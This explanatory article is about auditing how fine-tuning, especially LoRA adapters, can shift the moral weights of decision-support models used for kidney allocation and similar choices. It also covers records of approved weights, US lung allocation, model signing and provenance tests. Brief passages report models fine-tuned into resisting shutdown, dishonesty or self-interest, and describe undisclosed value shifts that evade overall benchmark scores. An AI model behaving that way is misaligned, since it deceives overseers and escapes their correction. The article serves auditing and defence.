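# Auditing who set the moral weights in a fine-tuned decision-support model

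## How a small adapter can change what a model favours

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who could receive it. Patient A is 32 and has no children. Patient B is 55 and has two children who depend on her. Neither drinks, and each would probably die within a year without the transplant. A doctor types both descriptions into a language model and asks who should get the kidney. The model recommends Patient B.

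Age, drinking and number of dependents are attributes, meaning features of a person or an outcome that can count for or against them in a recommendation. An attribute's moral weight is how much it counts. The language model here is a decision-support model, meaning that a person or institution uses its recommendation to make a consequential decision. It is still a decision-support model if a doctor always signs the form. A hospital could use such a model to assign beds, and a government agency could use one to decide who gets a benefit, with attributes such as need or disability instead of drinking.

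Some invented numbers help. Say the model's choices fit a simple score in which each year of youth adds 1 point and each dependent adds 20. The model then gives up 20 years of age for one dependent. That ratio of two moral weights is an exchange rate. Patient B's two children make up for 40 years, the age gap is only 23, and so B gets the kidney. Now somebody alters the model so that a dependent adds 5 points. Two children make up for only 10 years, and the kidney goes to A. Nothing in either patient's file has changed, and the model may write and answer medical questions exactly as well as before. (Doubling both moral weights would leave every choice where it was, which is why the ratio is the number to watch.)

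Researchers have already measured exchange rates in real models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured them between human lives in different countries, and reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The paper describes such priorities as unexpected, which leaves open who chose them, if anyone did.

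Auditing a model's moral weights means finding out what they are, whether they have changed, what changed them and who decided on the change. This is much easier if a responsible body, such as a hospital's ethics committee, has approved the weights in writing, or at least a range for each. These are declared weights. Without them, an auditor can still show that a model has changed, but has no approved standard to judge the change against.

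Engineers use "weights" for the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A language model has billions of these, and calling them parameters avoids confusion with moral weights. A vendor who "releases the weights" has released parameters, and a reader could go through all of them without learning a moral weight, such as how many years of age a dependent is worth in the model's decisions.

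### What an adapter adds

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under audit. If a vendor fine-tunes a developer's model and a hospital then fine-tunes the vendor's version, the vendor's version is the base model for an audit of the hospital's fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and produces a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA* to train an adapter instead, which is a small set of added parameters that changes the base model's behaviour. Their version is called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA.

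Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. As the network processes a text it computes activations, internal signals in the form of long lists of numbers, and each matrix turns one activation into another by multiplication. Call the matrix W₀ and the incoming activation x. The base model computes W₀x. With a LoRA attached, the model computes

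h = W₀x + ΔWx, where ΔW = (α/r)BA

Training leaves W₀ fixed and adjusts only the two thin matrices A and B. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The engineer picks a small number for the rank r, and the constant α sets the strength of the adapter's contribution. Hu and colleagues start A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out behaving exactly like the base model, and any later difference comes from training.

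A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 parameters. For a d by k matrix, a LoRA of rank r trains only r(d + k) parameters. At rank 8, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses for matrices of about this size, that comes to 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 0.4% of the original number.

Although the adapter is only 0.4% of the model's size, adding the product BA can alter every one of a matrix's 16.8 million entries, because BA is itself a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The low rank restricts the form of the alteration. Each row of A responds to one pattern in the incoming activation, and the matching column of B adds a fixed direction to the output in proportion to that response. Rank 8 gives eight such pairs for each matrix. If some pattern in the activations tracks whether a patient has dependents, a single pair could strengthen or weaken its influence.

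The algebra permits this, but real models may be messier. *CounterMoral* (2026) compared fine-tuning, LoRA and direct parameter editing for changing a model's moral judgments. It suggests that moral reasoning may be spread more widely across the parameters than factual knowledge is. The editing methods generally did better than fine-tuning, though the paper still considered LoRA the more practical choice overall. A LoRA usually covers many matrices at once, so it does not depend on finding a moral weight in one place.

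The network's last step turns activations into logits, the scores a model gives each possible next word or word fragment before they are converted to probabilities. When the answer has to be "A" or "B", the recommendation depends on the gap between two logits. A small change in the logits reverses the recommendation only when that gap is narrow. A shift in moral weights can therefore leave every easy case unchanged and still change who gets the kidney when two patients are nearly tied.

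Adapters also need little storage. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customised version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The base model and a hundred adapters therefore take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An operator can keep one base model in memory and swap adapters as requests arrive, or merge an adapter into the base model by computing W₀ + ΔW once and storing the result. The merged model has the same shape as the base model and runs at the same speed, with no separate adapter file for anyone to notice.

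### Who can add one

After a language model is trained, it usually passes through several parties before a doctor reads its recommendation. Any of these parties with access to the parameters or to a fine-tuning service can change the moral weights.

The developer trains the original model and keeps revising it. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update their models without renaming them. Kaplan cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

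An integrator then builds a product, such as a triage tool, on the developer's model and may fine-tune it on sample cases so that its answers fit the form a ward uses. Medical triage is one of Kaplan's examples of what businesses fine-tune models for. A reseller may put its own name on the product and adapt it to another country's language or rules. Finally, the hospital or agency may fine-tune the product on its own past decisions. This last step deserves the most suspicion, although it sounds the most innocent. If a transplant committee passed over heavy drinkers for ten years, a model trained to imitate the committee will tend to do the same, whether or not anyone approved that as policy.

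None of this takes much money or skill. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) write in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* that public model hubs and light adapters have made models cheap to specialise and easy to share. For their study, they collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

Changes from successive adapters also add together. If the integrator adds ΔW₁ and the hospital adds ΔW₂, the running model uses W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂, and once both have merged their adapters, nobody can separate the two changes without earlier versions of the model. An auditor who has two versions can compare their parameters (weight diffing), while one who can only send them questions can compare their outputs on the same inputs (behavioural diffing). A hospital that rents a model over the internet can normally do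 only behavioural diffing, and only if the vendor has kept the old version running. Finding out who set a moral weight therefore depends heavily on provenance, the checkable history of a model's base, data and modifications, and of the people who made them.

### People and models on the same choices

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models three sets of choices that earlier researchers had put to human volunteers. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of DeepSeek. All nine are now old, so the results are poor evidence about what today's models favour, but they are still good evidence about the ways a model's preferences can differ from a population's.

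The first set has 14 pairs of patients. Each patient is 18, 32, 55 or 90 years old, had zero to two drinks a day before diagnosis, and has zero to two dependents. In nine pairs the patients differ in only one attribute, and the other five involve a trade-off. Each model went through the set 60 times. Like most people, the models chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker. People also favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly favoured the one with fewer. Some models agreed with people when only the number of dependents differed, but not when age or drinking differed as well.

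Answers also varied far more between people than between repeated runs of the same model. Across the 14 pairs, 17.31% of human answers favoured the patient most people did not choose. The share of a model's answers that differed from its own majority choice ranged from 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

The second set was designed to show how attributes rank against each other. It has eight patient profiles, which make 28 possible pairs and cover every combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). The human data come from 289 respondents, and each model answered 30 times. The respondents and the models agreed on the two highest-ranked profiles and the two lowest. They differed on the middle profiles, where people put age ahead of drinking and many of the models did the reverse. A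 model can therefore match people on each attribute alone but weigh the attributes differently against each other, and a test that varies one attribute at a time will miss this difference.

In some models, one attribute decided every choice. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even when that meant choosing a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day and a history of cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the ages. People sometimes passed over a younger patient who drank heavily and had been seriously ill. Dickerson and colleagues compare the models' pattern to lexicographic ordering, the way a dictionary sorts words by first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Such a model has no exchange rate between attributes, at least within the range tested, because no amount of the others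 makes up for the dominant one.

The third set adds contested attributes such as serious crimes committed, years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. When one patient was better on every count, models and people agreed almost perfectly. When the attributes conflicted, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. They tended not to trade off past crimes against child dependents at all. They also gave more moral weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

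The appendix reports that, in the second set, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when their earlier answers stayed in the conversation. When each question was asked without those answers, both models put age strictly ahead of drinking, though their parameters had not changed. An auditor who compares last year's model with this year's and lets the prompt format change in between can therefore find a reversal that has nothing to do with any adapter.

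### What 3,960 choices changed

Dickerson and colleagues then tried to change what the models favoured, using a dataset in which 132 people had each decided 40 kidney cases, described by age, drinking and dependents. Each person's first 30 decisions were used for training (3,960 examples) and the last 10 for testing (1,320). The researchers fitted LoRAs to four open models in a single pass through the training data. They set both the rank and α to 32, so the scaling factor α/r was 1. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of that rank has 262,144 numbers, 1.6% as many as the original matrix.

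Every experiment was run twice, once with only Patient A and Patient B as options and once with a coin flip as a third option. Accuracy here means the percentage of held-out human decisions that the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Accuracy with two options | Gain in points | Accuracy with coin flip | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | from 58.03 to 76.67 | 18.64 | from 45.23 to 65.83 | 20.60 |
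| Llama-3.1-8B | from 56.89 to 73.64 | 16.75 | from 45.91 to 59.39 | 13.48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | from 56.06 to 72.12 | 16.06 | from 41.36 to 56.39 | 15.03 |
| Gemma-3-4B | from 54.32 to 69.32 | 15.00 | from 40.91 to 57.35 | 16.44 |

Before training, the models did little better than guessing. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen-3-14B predicted 76.67% of the choices, up from 58.03%. That is about as good as simple methods get on this data, since a decision tree fitted to the same choices scored 77.56%. Much of the remaining error probably comes from disagreement between people, which no single set of moral weights can reproduce. When the researchers fitted a small neural network to each person separately in a related test, accuracy reached 82.44%.

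Before training, the models picked the lighter drinker much less often than the volunteers did, and afterwards they picked that patient at close to the volunteers' rate. They also became less likely to choose the patient with fewer dependents, which again brought them closer to the volunteers. The paper reports only rates of choice, so it shows which way the moral weights moved but not how many years of age a dependent was worth before or after training.

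The models learned the human's coin flips less well. None of the four flipped a coin before training, and all of them did so fairly often afterwards. But over 60% of their flips fell on cases that the human had decided outright, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the human had flipped. They had learned roughly how often to flip but not in which cases, so an auditor who checked only the overall rate of flips would have called the training a success.

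*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same authors, reports more discouraging results for adapters. The team trained LoRAs on human judgments about whether a share of some divided goods was acceptable. One model, Phi-4-14B, improved on some questions, mainly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the division was fair. Another, Gemma-3-27B, lost over 40% of its accuracy on questions that asked whether it would swap its share for someone else's. Han and colleagues blame the small size of the available datasets. Whatever the cause, a party that trains an adapter to install one set of moral weights may end up with another, so a memo recording its intent is weak evidence of what the model now does.

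The cases in the kidney experiment leave out tissue compatibility, logistics and law, all of which real allocation depends on. The volunteers came mostly from Western, educated, relatively rich populations. The test cases came from the same 132 people as the training cases, so nobody knows how well the adapted models would predict anyone else's choices. The experiment also measured only kidney choices, so it can't show that the rest of each model's behaviour stayed the same.

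### From a wanted shift to an unwanted one

Dickerson and colleagues deliberately moved their models toward human choices and published their method. Someone could use the same method to produce an unwanted or undisclosed shift, though this is an inference from their result.

Deliberate changes should be possible too, because the training procedure is the same whether the labels come from 132 volunteers or from a vendor's spreadsheet. Other researchers have already chosen the labels themselves. *Geometry of Values* (2026) trained models to put one value ahead of another. For each of 3,200 dilemmas, the preferred answer was the option that fitted the value the researchers had put first, and the adapter for the smaller of the two models had a rank of only 4. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports that fine-tuning gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini attribute weights that the researchers had chosen.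 The researchers then asked the models which attributes they weigh and how heavily.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest direct test of an unwanted shift. The model had to recommend one of two occupations to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Only the names and pronouns signalling the person's gender varied, so gender should have had no moral weight. The researchers deliberately corrupted the training labels by reversing, with a set probability, those that went against the gender stereotype. They then fitted a reward model, a second model that scores answers, to the corrupted labels, used it to select the best-scoring answers, and fine-tuned on those.

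The more labels Gaebler and colleagues reversed, the more often the fine-tuned model recommended the stereotypical job. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. This is very close to what an auditor fears, because a small distortion in the labels gave moral weight to an attribute that should have none, and the effect reached a task an auditor would have had little reason to check. Little of the bias came through when they instead used a reward model restricted to a written list of scored criteria.

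In a separate experiment in the same paper, the researchers varied how much the training rewarded liberal or conservative arguments. The resulting models differed in political lean about as widely as existing models do. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, though some scored lower than they had before fine-tuning. A buyer who looked only at those scores would have had little reason to suspect a change in political lean.

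The evidence on accidental changes is broader and less exact. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compared how two ordinary kinds of training data, neither of them about ethics, affected a model's moral reasoning. The model scored 46.4% on English questions after training on general helpfulness data and 71.9% after training on coding data. But the score measures the quality of moral reasoning, and a model could reason worse about a trade-off and still favour the same side. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) is closer to the question of moral weights. It finds that aligning a model to one value also shifts its other values, in patterns that resemble how human values relate to each other. A hospital that corrects how its model weighs a patient's drinking should therefore check whether the correction also changed how it weighs dependents.

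*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a careful reader would struggle to catch the problem in the training data. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find 6,575 datasets, each of about 150 examples, that read like normal training material but cause some unrelated behaviour in a model fine-tuned on them with LoRA. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers shown a sample of these datasets identified a behaviour that the data would cause. Guessing would have given 50%, and a leading language model scored 86%. Because the search targeted datasets with side effects, the count doesn't measure how often an ordinary dataset causes unexpected behaviour, and the behaviours were things like resisting shutdown rather than preferring one patient to another. But Ye and colleagues also cite an unintended case, in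 which a dataset meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and the company found out only after release.

None of these experiments adds an adapter to a working allocation tool without telling its users and measures the exchange rates between patients before and after. Until one does, the claim that an adapter could change those rates unnoticed in a hospital is an inference from separate results. Those results support the claim well for a deliberate change. For an accidental change, they show that fine-tuning has side effects on values, but the size of any effect on a given moral weight is unknown.

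Kaplan's experiments suggest how a routine check could miss such a change. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested several dispositions separately. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Such results are often reported as a single overall score, which would not have shown these changes because they were concentrated in a few dimensions. A vendor could truthfully say that a new version "performs the same overall" even if a dependent's weight had fallen from 20 years to 5.

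## What the record of a moral weight must contain

Suppose a hospital suspects that its model now gives a dependent the same weight as 5 years of age, when it used to give one the same weight as 20. An auditor should first ask for the moral-weight record, which would show whether anyone approved either figure. No standard form exists for this record, but its fields follow fairly directly from what an auditor has to check.

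The record should first state the decision the model supports, narrowly enough to test, such as "recommends which of two compatible adults gets a donor kidney." "Supports transplant care" is too loose, because a vendor could apply the same moral weights to allocating dialysis slots without contradicting it.

The record must also list the attributes the model may use and those it may not. If an attribute is on neither list, probably nobody has thought about it. The barred list should include stand-ins for the barred attributes. A model that may not use income can roughly infer it from a postcode, and the model that Gaebler and colleagues trained could infer a person's gender only from names and pronouns.

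The declared weights are best expressed as exchange rates, since only their ratios affect choices. Each rate needs limits on where it applies (for example, whether a third dependent counts as much as the first) and a tolerance for how far the running model may deviate from it before someone has to act.

The record must also show whose judgments those numbers reflect, how conflicting judgments were combined, and who approved the result. These are easy to confuse. Volunteers who answer a survey haven't approved anything, and the committee that approves the result may never learn how many of them disagreed.

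The record must next describe the implementation, meaning the training data, the base model and the training run that turned the numbers into an adapter. It must also include the exchange rates measured after training, because training may not produce the intended weights. Finally, it must give an expiry date for the approval, which should end earlier if the model is fine-tuned further or the base model is replaced.

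### A sample record from the kidney study

Dickerson and colleagues described their training in enough detail to fill in a trial record. The table assumes that a hospital wants to use their Qwen-3-14B adapter, although the researchers never proposed this.

| Field | Entry | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision supported | Which of two patients gets the only available kidney, in invented cases | Whether the same moral weights suit real patients |
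| Attributes allowed | Age, drinks per day before diagnosis, child dependents | Whether drinking counts as a health risk or as a fault |
| Attributes barred | None listed | Race, sex, income, disability and whatever else a real file contains |
| Declared weights and tolerances | None | All of them |
| Whose judgments | 132 survey participants, 30 decisions each | Whether lay volunteers should set moral weights |
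| How disagreement was aggregated | One pool of 3,960 decisions, each counting once | What happens to minority views |
| Approved by | No one | Which body would have the authority |
| Data and training run | Survey answers; Qwen3-14B; rank 32, α 32, one pass, learning rate 0.0002 | Random seed, exact copy of the base model |
| Expires | No date | What would trigger a review |

The technical row is nearly complete. An engineer could almost rebuild the adapter from it, but a hospital's ethics committee could not learn from it how many years of age difference the model treats as equal to having one dependent.

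The study's wording raises the question about drinking. The instructions described the operation as "almost always successful", so a volunteer who passed over a heavy drinker was probably not worried about the surgery. The volunteer may have expected the drinker to damage the new kidney or thought the drinker deserved it less. A hospital might accept the health reason and bar the other, but the choices don't show which reason the volunteer had.

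### Whose judgments, and what becomes of the minority

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), researchers paid lay people 85 cents each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. The researchers kept only the categories that more people wanted in than out. This is a cheap way to draft the lists of allowed and barred attributes, but they called the procedure a proof of concept and wrote that a real exchange would need medical experts and other stakeholders to help set the weights.

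The argument for using volunteers is that a surgeon has no special authority on how much a patient's children should count. One objection is that age and drinking also affect how well a transplant works, and someone who sees three numbers about each patient can't separate the medical question from the moral one. A sensible division is for clinicians to predict outcomes and a wider group to decide how much each outcome counts.

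The aggregation field has to cover the software's settings as well as the training data, because both affect how disagreement within the group is handled. Suppose 60 of 100 volunteers choose Patient A in some case and 40 choose Patient B. A model that learns to predict their answers does best by giving A a probability of 60%, which preserves the disagreement. But if the hospital's software always displays the more likely answer, it recommends A every time and the 40 volunteers have no effect. If the software instead draws an answer at random using the model's probabilities, it recommends B 40% of the time, but two identical pairs of patients can receive opposite recommendations.

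Averaging the moral weights doesn't avoid the problem, because the average may be a weight nobody holds. If 60 people count a dependent as 20 years and 40 count one as nothing, the average is 12 years. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing the user several plausible recommendations with their frequencies. This keeps the minority view visible, but somebody still has to choose a patient.

The record should also preserve each person's answers, without names, because a model may not be able to reconstruct them later. In a side experiment, Dickerson and colleagues showed general-purpose models 20 of one person's decisions and asked them to predict that person's next 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 58.47% to 64.24% accuracy, and GPT-4o got worse. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 76.56%.

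Even the size of the minority depends on the survey's design. The kidney study's human decisions come from McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Indecision Modeling*, also describes a pilot with 15 kidney cases, in which one group of 60 people had to choose a patient every time and another group of 62 could flip a coin instead. In the group that had to choose, 16.6% of the votes went to the less popular patient. In the other group, that patient's share was 11.3% if the coin flips are left out and 22.7% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduced the forced choices, and the differences were too large to be explained by chance. A record that contains only "majority preference of 132 people" is incomplete, because it must also include the options those people had and how anyone undecided was counted.

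### What existing formats leave out

Vendors already have several formats for describing models and data. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short reports on a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are lists of questions for a dataset's creators to answer. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an AI system's parts. Two widely used formats for these lists are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP.

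| Format | Fields that could hold a value choice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended and out-of-scope uses; groups tested; ethical considerations, including whether the model informs decisions central to human life | Exchange rates, tolerances, approving body, expiry of the approval |
| Datasheet | Who created and paid for the dataset; who collected it and for what pay; labelling; ethical review | How conflicting judgments became one label; the moral weights of any model trained on the data |
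| SPDX 3.0 | Domain; limitations; training information; safety risk level; a dataset's intended use and known bias | Allowed and barred attributes, exchange rates, whose judgments, who approved them |
| CycloneDX | Use cases; ethical considerations; fairness assessments listing groups at risk, benefits and harms | Exchange rates, tolerances, how judgments were aggregated |

Of the four, datasheets come closest to recording where the judgments came from, and model cards come closest to recording the decision. None has a dedicated field for a statement like "one dependent counts for 10 to 15 years of age". A vendor could put that statement in a free-text field such as "ethical considerations", but the document would be just as valid if the vendor wrote instead that the model may reflect biases in its training data. An auditor therefore learns very little about moral weights from a complete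 model card.

A fifth format is probably unnecessary. Both kinds of bill of materials can link to outside documents, so a vendor could keep the moral-weight record as a separate file and link to it from the adapter's entry. CycloneDX also supports signed attestations, which could record the approval.

### How US lung allocation publishes its weights

The United States already has something close to a moral-weight record for donor lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for sharing organs, scores every candidate out of 100 for each lung and ranks the highest scorer first. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the percentages that make up the score, which changed on 7 May 2026.

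| Component | Before | Since 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Under 18 when joining the waiting list | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Blood type that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
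| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how OPTN's lung committee arrived at the earlier percentages. Analysts first worked out the weights implied by the old rules, which OPTN had never done before. Those rules sorted candidates into distance bands before applying most other criteria. For adult donors, this amounted to a score that gave 81% of the weight to proximity and only 10% to medical priority.

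The committee then ran a public exercise in which 196 people, including patients and transplant professionals, compared attributes in pairs. They ranked children, survival and hard-to-match patients highest. Efficiency generally ranked low, except among people connected with the organizations that recover organs. After simulations of ten sets of percentages, the committee chose one. A separate analysis found that putting more than 10% on blood type would overcorrect and leave patients with types A and AB worse off.

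Public comment ran from 3 August to 30 September 2021, and the Board considered the proposal that December. Some respondents wanted survival after a transplant to count for less, because doctors predict it less reliably than survival on the waiting list. The committee kept the two weights equal and published its reasons. A hospital's ethics committee could copy most of this procedure on a smaller scale.

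The percentages in the table are only maximums. The formulas that assign points within them matter as much, because nobody could work out the trade-offs between factors from the table alone. Under the current distance formula, a candidate loses 2.25 points over the first 400 nautical miles and 9 more over the next 600. Having blood type O instead of AB is worth 4.72 points, which outweighs any difference in distance within the first 400 miles and equals about 315 miles within the next 600.

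A formula can also change while its percentage stays the same. Neeraj Sinha, commenting on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, writes that transplant rates for type O patients fell unexpectedly after the new score began in March 2023, and that OPTN raised these patients' points that September. Blood type counted for 5% both before and after the change, so a moral-weight record that listed only percentages would not have shown the correction.

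The 2026 change followed a different procedure. OPTN (2025) records that the Board passed it 30 to 2 as an emergency measure, with public comment to come afterwards. It expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it. The federal agency that oversees OPTN had found that more lungs were going to patients out of the order the score set, and the Board wanted lungs to travel less so that the order would be easier to follow. It moved 5 points to distance from the other components, in proportion to their weights, so only the exchange rates involving distance changed. A child's status is still worth four times a previous donation.

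Accounts of who supported the change differ. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group campaigning against it, says the lung committee unanimously opposed it. According to OPTN's summary of the meeting, the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score at that time, but voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that 15% for distance was the most responsible option if the Board decided it had to act at once. "Approved by the committee" and "opposed by the committee" would both mislead, so the approval field should give the votes, any conditions and the dissent.

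The comment page's table of "current" percentages shows the ones from before May 2026, although, according to a note above it, some of the changes are already in effect. An auditor who copied that table would have tested for the wrong weights, so each version of a record needs the date it took effect.

The precedent has one large limit. The lung score is a formula, so changing its published numbers changes the ranking, but writing a number in a record doesn't change a language model. The hospital still has to measure whether training produced the recorded number.

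### When judgments do not fit a single number

The objection that these weights are falsely precise has some force, because people don't think in exact exchange rates. The comment page gives the survival components as 23.6111%, a figure produced by cutting 25 proportionally, and no one ever judged that survival should count for exactly that much.

People's judgments are also often not linear. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes people who ask only whether a patient has any dependents and ignore the number. If the first dependent is worth 20 years of age to such a person and the second nothing, a straight line fitted to those values gives 10 years per dependent, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Others count how many attributes favour each patient. No exchange rate describes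 this rule, under which being one year younger and having one drink fewer beats having five children.

A record can hold a curve or a step as easily as a single number, which solves part of this problem. The lung score, for example, uses a curve for urgency. A candidate who would probably die almost at once without a transplant gets the full 23.61 points, while one who can expect to live half the year gets about 3.9.

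Instability is harder to deal with, and here a committee should declare ranges and example cases. Suppose it declares that a dependent counts for 10 to 15 years of age. A 55-year-old with two dependents is then treated as 20 to 30 years younger. At any value in the range, she should get the kidney ahead of a childless 42-year-old and lose it to a childless 18-year-old. Against a childless 32-year-old the gap is 23 years, so the range doesn't settle the case, and the committee can state in the record that it will decide such cases itself. The two clear cases also make good tests. A model that counts a dependent as 20 years would wrongly favour her over the 18-year-old, and one that counts a dependent as 5 years would wrongly favour the 42-year-old over her.

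Some people refuse to trade off certain attributes at all, so the record needs priority rules for them, such as "the younger patient comes first, but between patients less than five years apart, the lighter drinker does". Such rules can have flaws that are easy to miss. Suppose three patients are aged 30, 34 and 38, and the oldest drinks least and the youngest most. The 34-year-old beats the 30-year-old, the 38-year-old beats the 34-year-old, and the 30-year-old beats the 38-year-old, so no patient comes first. Before approving its rules, a committee should test them on groups of three patients.

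A committee may be tempted to declare a range so wide that nobody objects. The hospital's model would have fallen within a range of 5 to 20 years per dependent both before and after the change the hospital suspects. One defensible way to set the width is to ask the same people about the same cases a few weeks later and measure how much their answers change. If the answers change by 15 years, the committee doesn't yet have a moral weight to declare.

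## Checking which model and adapter are running

A hospital can have a complete moral-weight record and still be running a different adapter from the one recorded. An engineer might restore last year's adapter after a server failure, or a cloud provider might move its customers to a newer base model. Some sellers also lie about which model they provide. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined services that resell access to well-known models and found one that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. If the running model isn't the recorded one, the approved exchange rates describe a model the hospital isn't using.

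### With the files: hashes, signatures and a manifest

An auditor who can open the files should start by hashing them. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one parameter gives a completely different one. If the hash of the adapter on the hospital's server matches the hash in the record, it is the recorded adapter. The auditor should compute the hash on the server the doctors use, because a vendor could email the recorded hash while running a different adapter.

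A digital signature adds the identity of whoever vouched for the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a format for signing models, and *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software for it. The signer makes a manifest that lists every file in a bundle with its hash, then signs the manifest. The person checking the signature supplies the expected signer's identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The check fails if somebody else signed or if any listed file has changed.

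For a decision-support model, the manifest should cover everything that can change a recommendation:

- the base model and the adapter
- the adapter's configuration file
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into word fragments
- the system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions to the model
- settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words

The configuration file is easy to forget, but it usually holds the constant α. Doubling α doubles the adapter's effect without changing the file that holds A and B, so an auditor who hashed only the parameters would miss the change.

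The system prompt matters just as much. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. The hospital could also put the moral-weight record in the signed bundle, so nobody can replace the adapter or the record without invalidating the signature.

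Merging an adapter into the base model produces a file that matches neither one's hash and doesn't show which changes came from the adapter. Compression also changes the hash. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, for example, rounds it to one of 16 levels, which alters the file throughout and can change the model's answer in a nearly tied case. So a mismatch doesn't prove wrongdoing. An auditor who has the recorded base model and adapter can repeat the merge and hash the result, but a different software version may round the last digit differently and produce a different hash. The vendor should therefore hash and sign the merged, compressed file that it runs, and keep the separate base model and adapter.

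### With queries only: finding the parent

A hospital that rents its model usually can't hash anything, but it can still test which base model the product came from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that relies on how a fine-tuned model tends to continue a text the way its parent does.

1. Draw T short random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" is useless, because almost any model would continue it with "be".
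2. Send the prompts to the running model, the suspected parent and several control models, and record each one's most likely next token (a word or word fragment). The controls should resemble the suspected parent but have no part in the running model's ancestry.
3. Compute μ, the share of prompts on which the running model agrees with the suspected parent, and μᵢ, the share on which it agrees with control i.
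4. For each control, use a z-test to check whether μ is larger than μᵢ by more than chance would explain. In its usual form, z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2a(1 − a)/T), where a is the average of μ and μᵢ. Each z gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.
5. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the k-th with 0.05/(m − k + 1). This is the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the comparisons at 5% or less. Conclude that the suspect is the parent only if every comparison passes.

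Suppose a triage tool agrees with the suspected parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with two controls on 55% and 41%. The z-scores are about 3.2 and 9.4. Both p-values are below 0.001, under the limits of 0.025 and 0.05, so the tool counts as a descendant of the suspected parent. If there are several possible parents, the auditor picks the model with the highest agreement, stops if it is a control, and otherwise tests it against all the others.

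Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of models from Hugging Face. In the table, precision is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of actual descendants it identified.

| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
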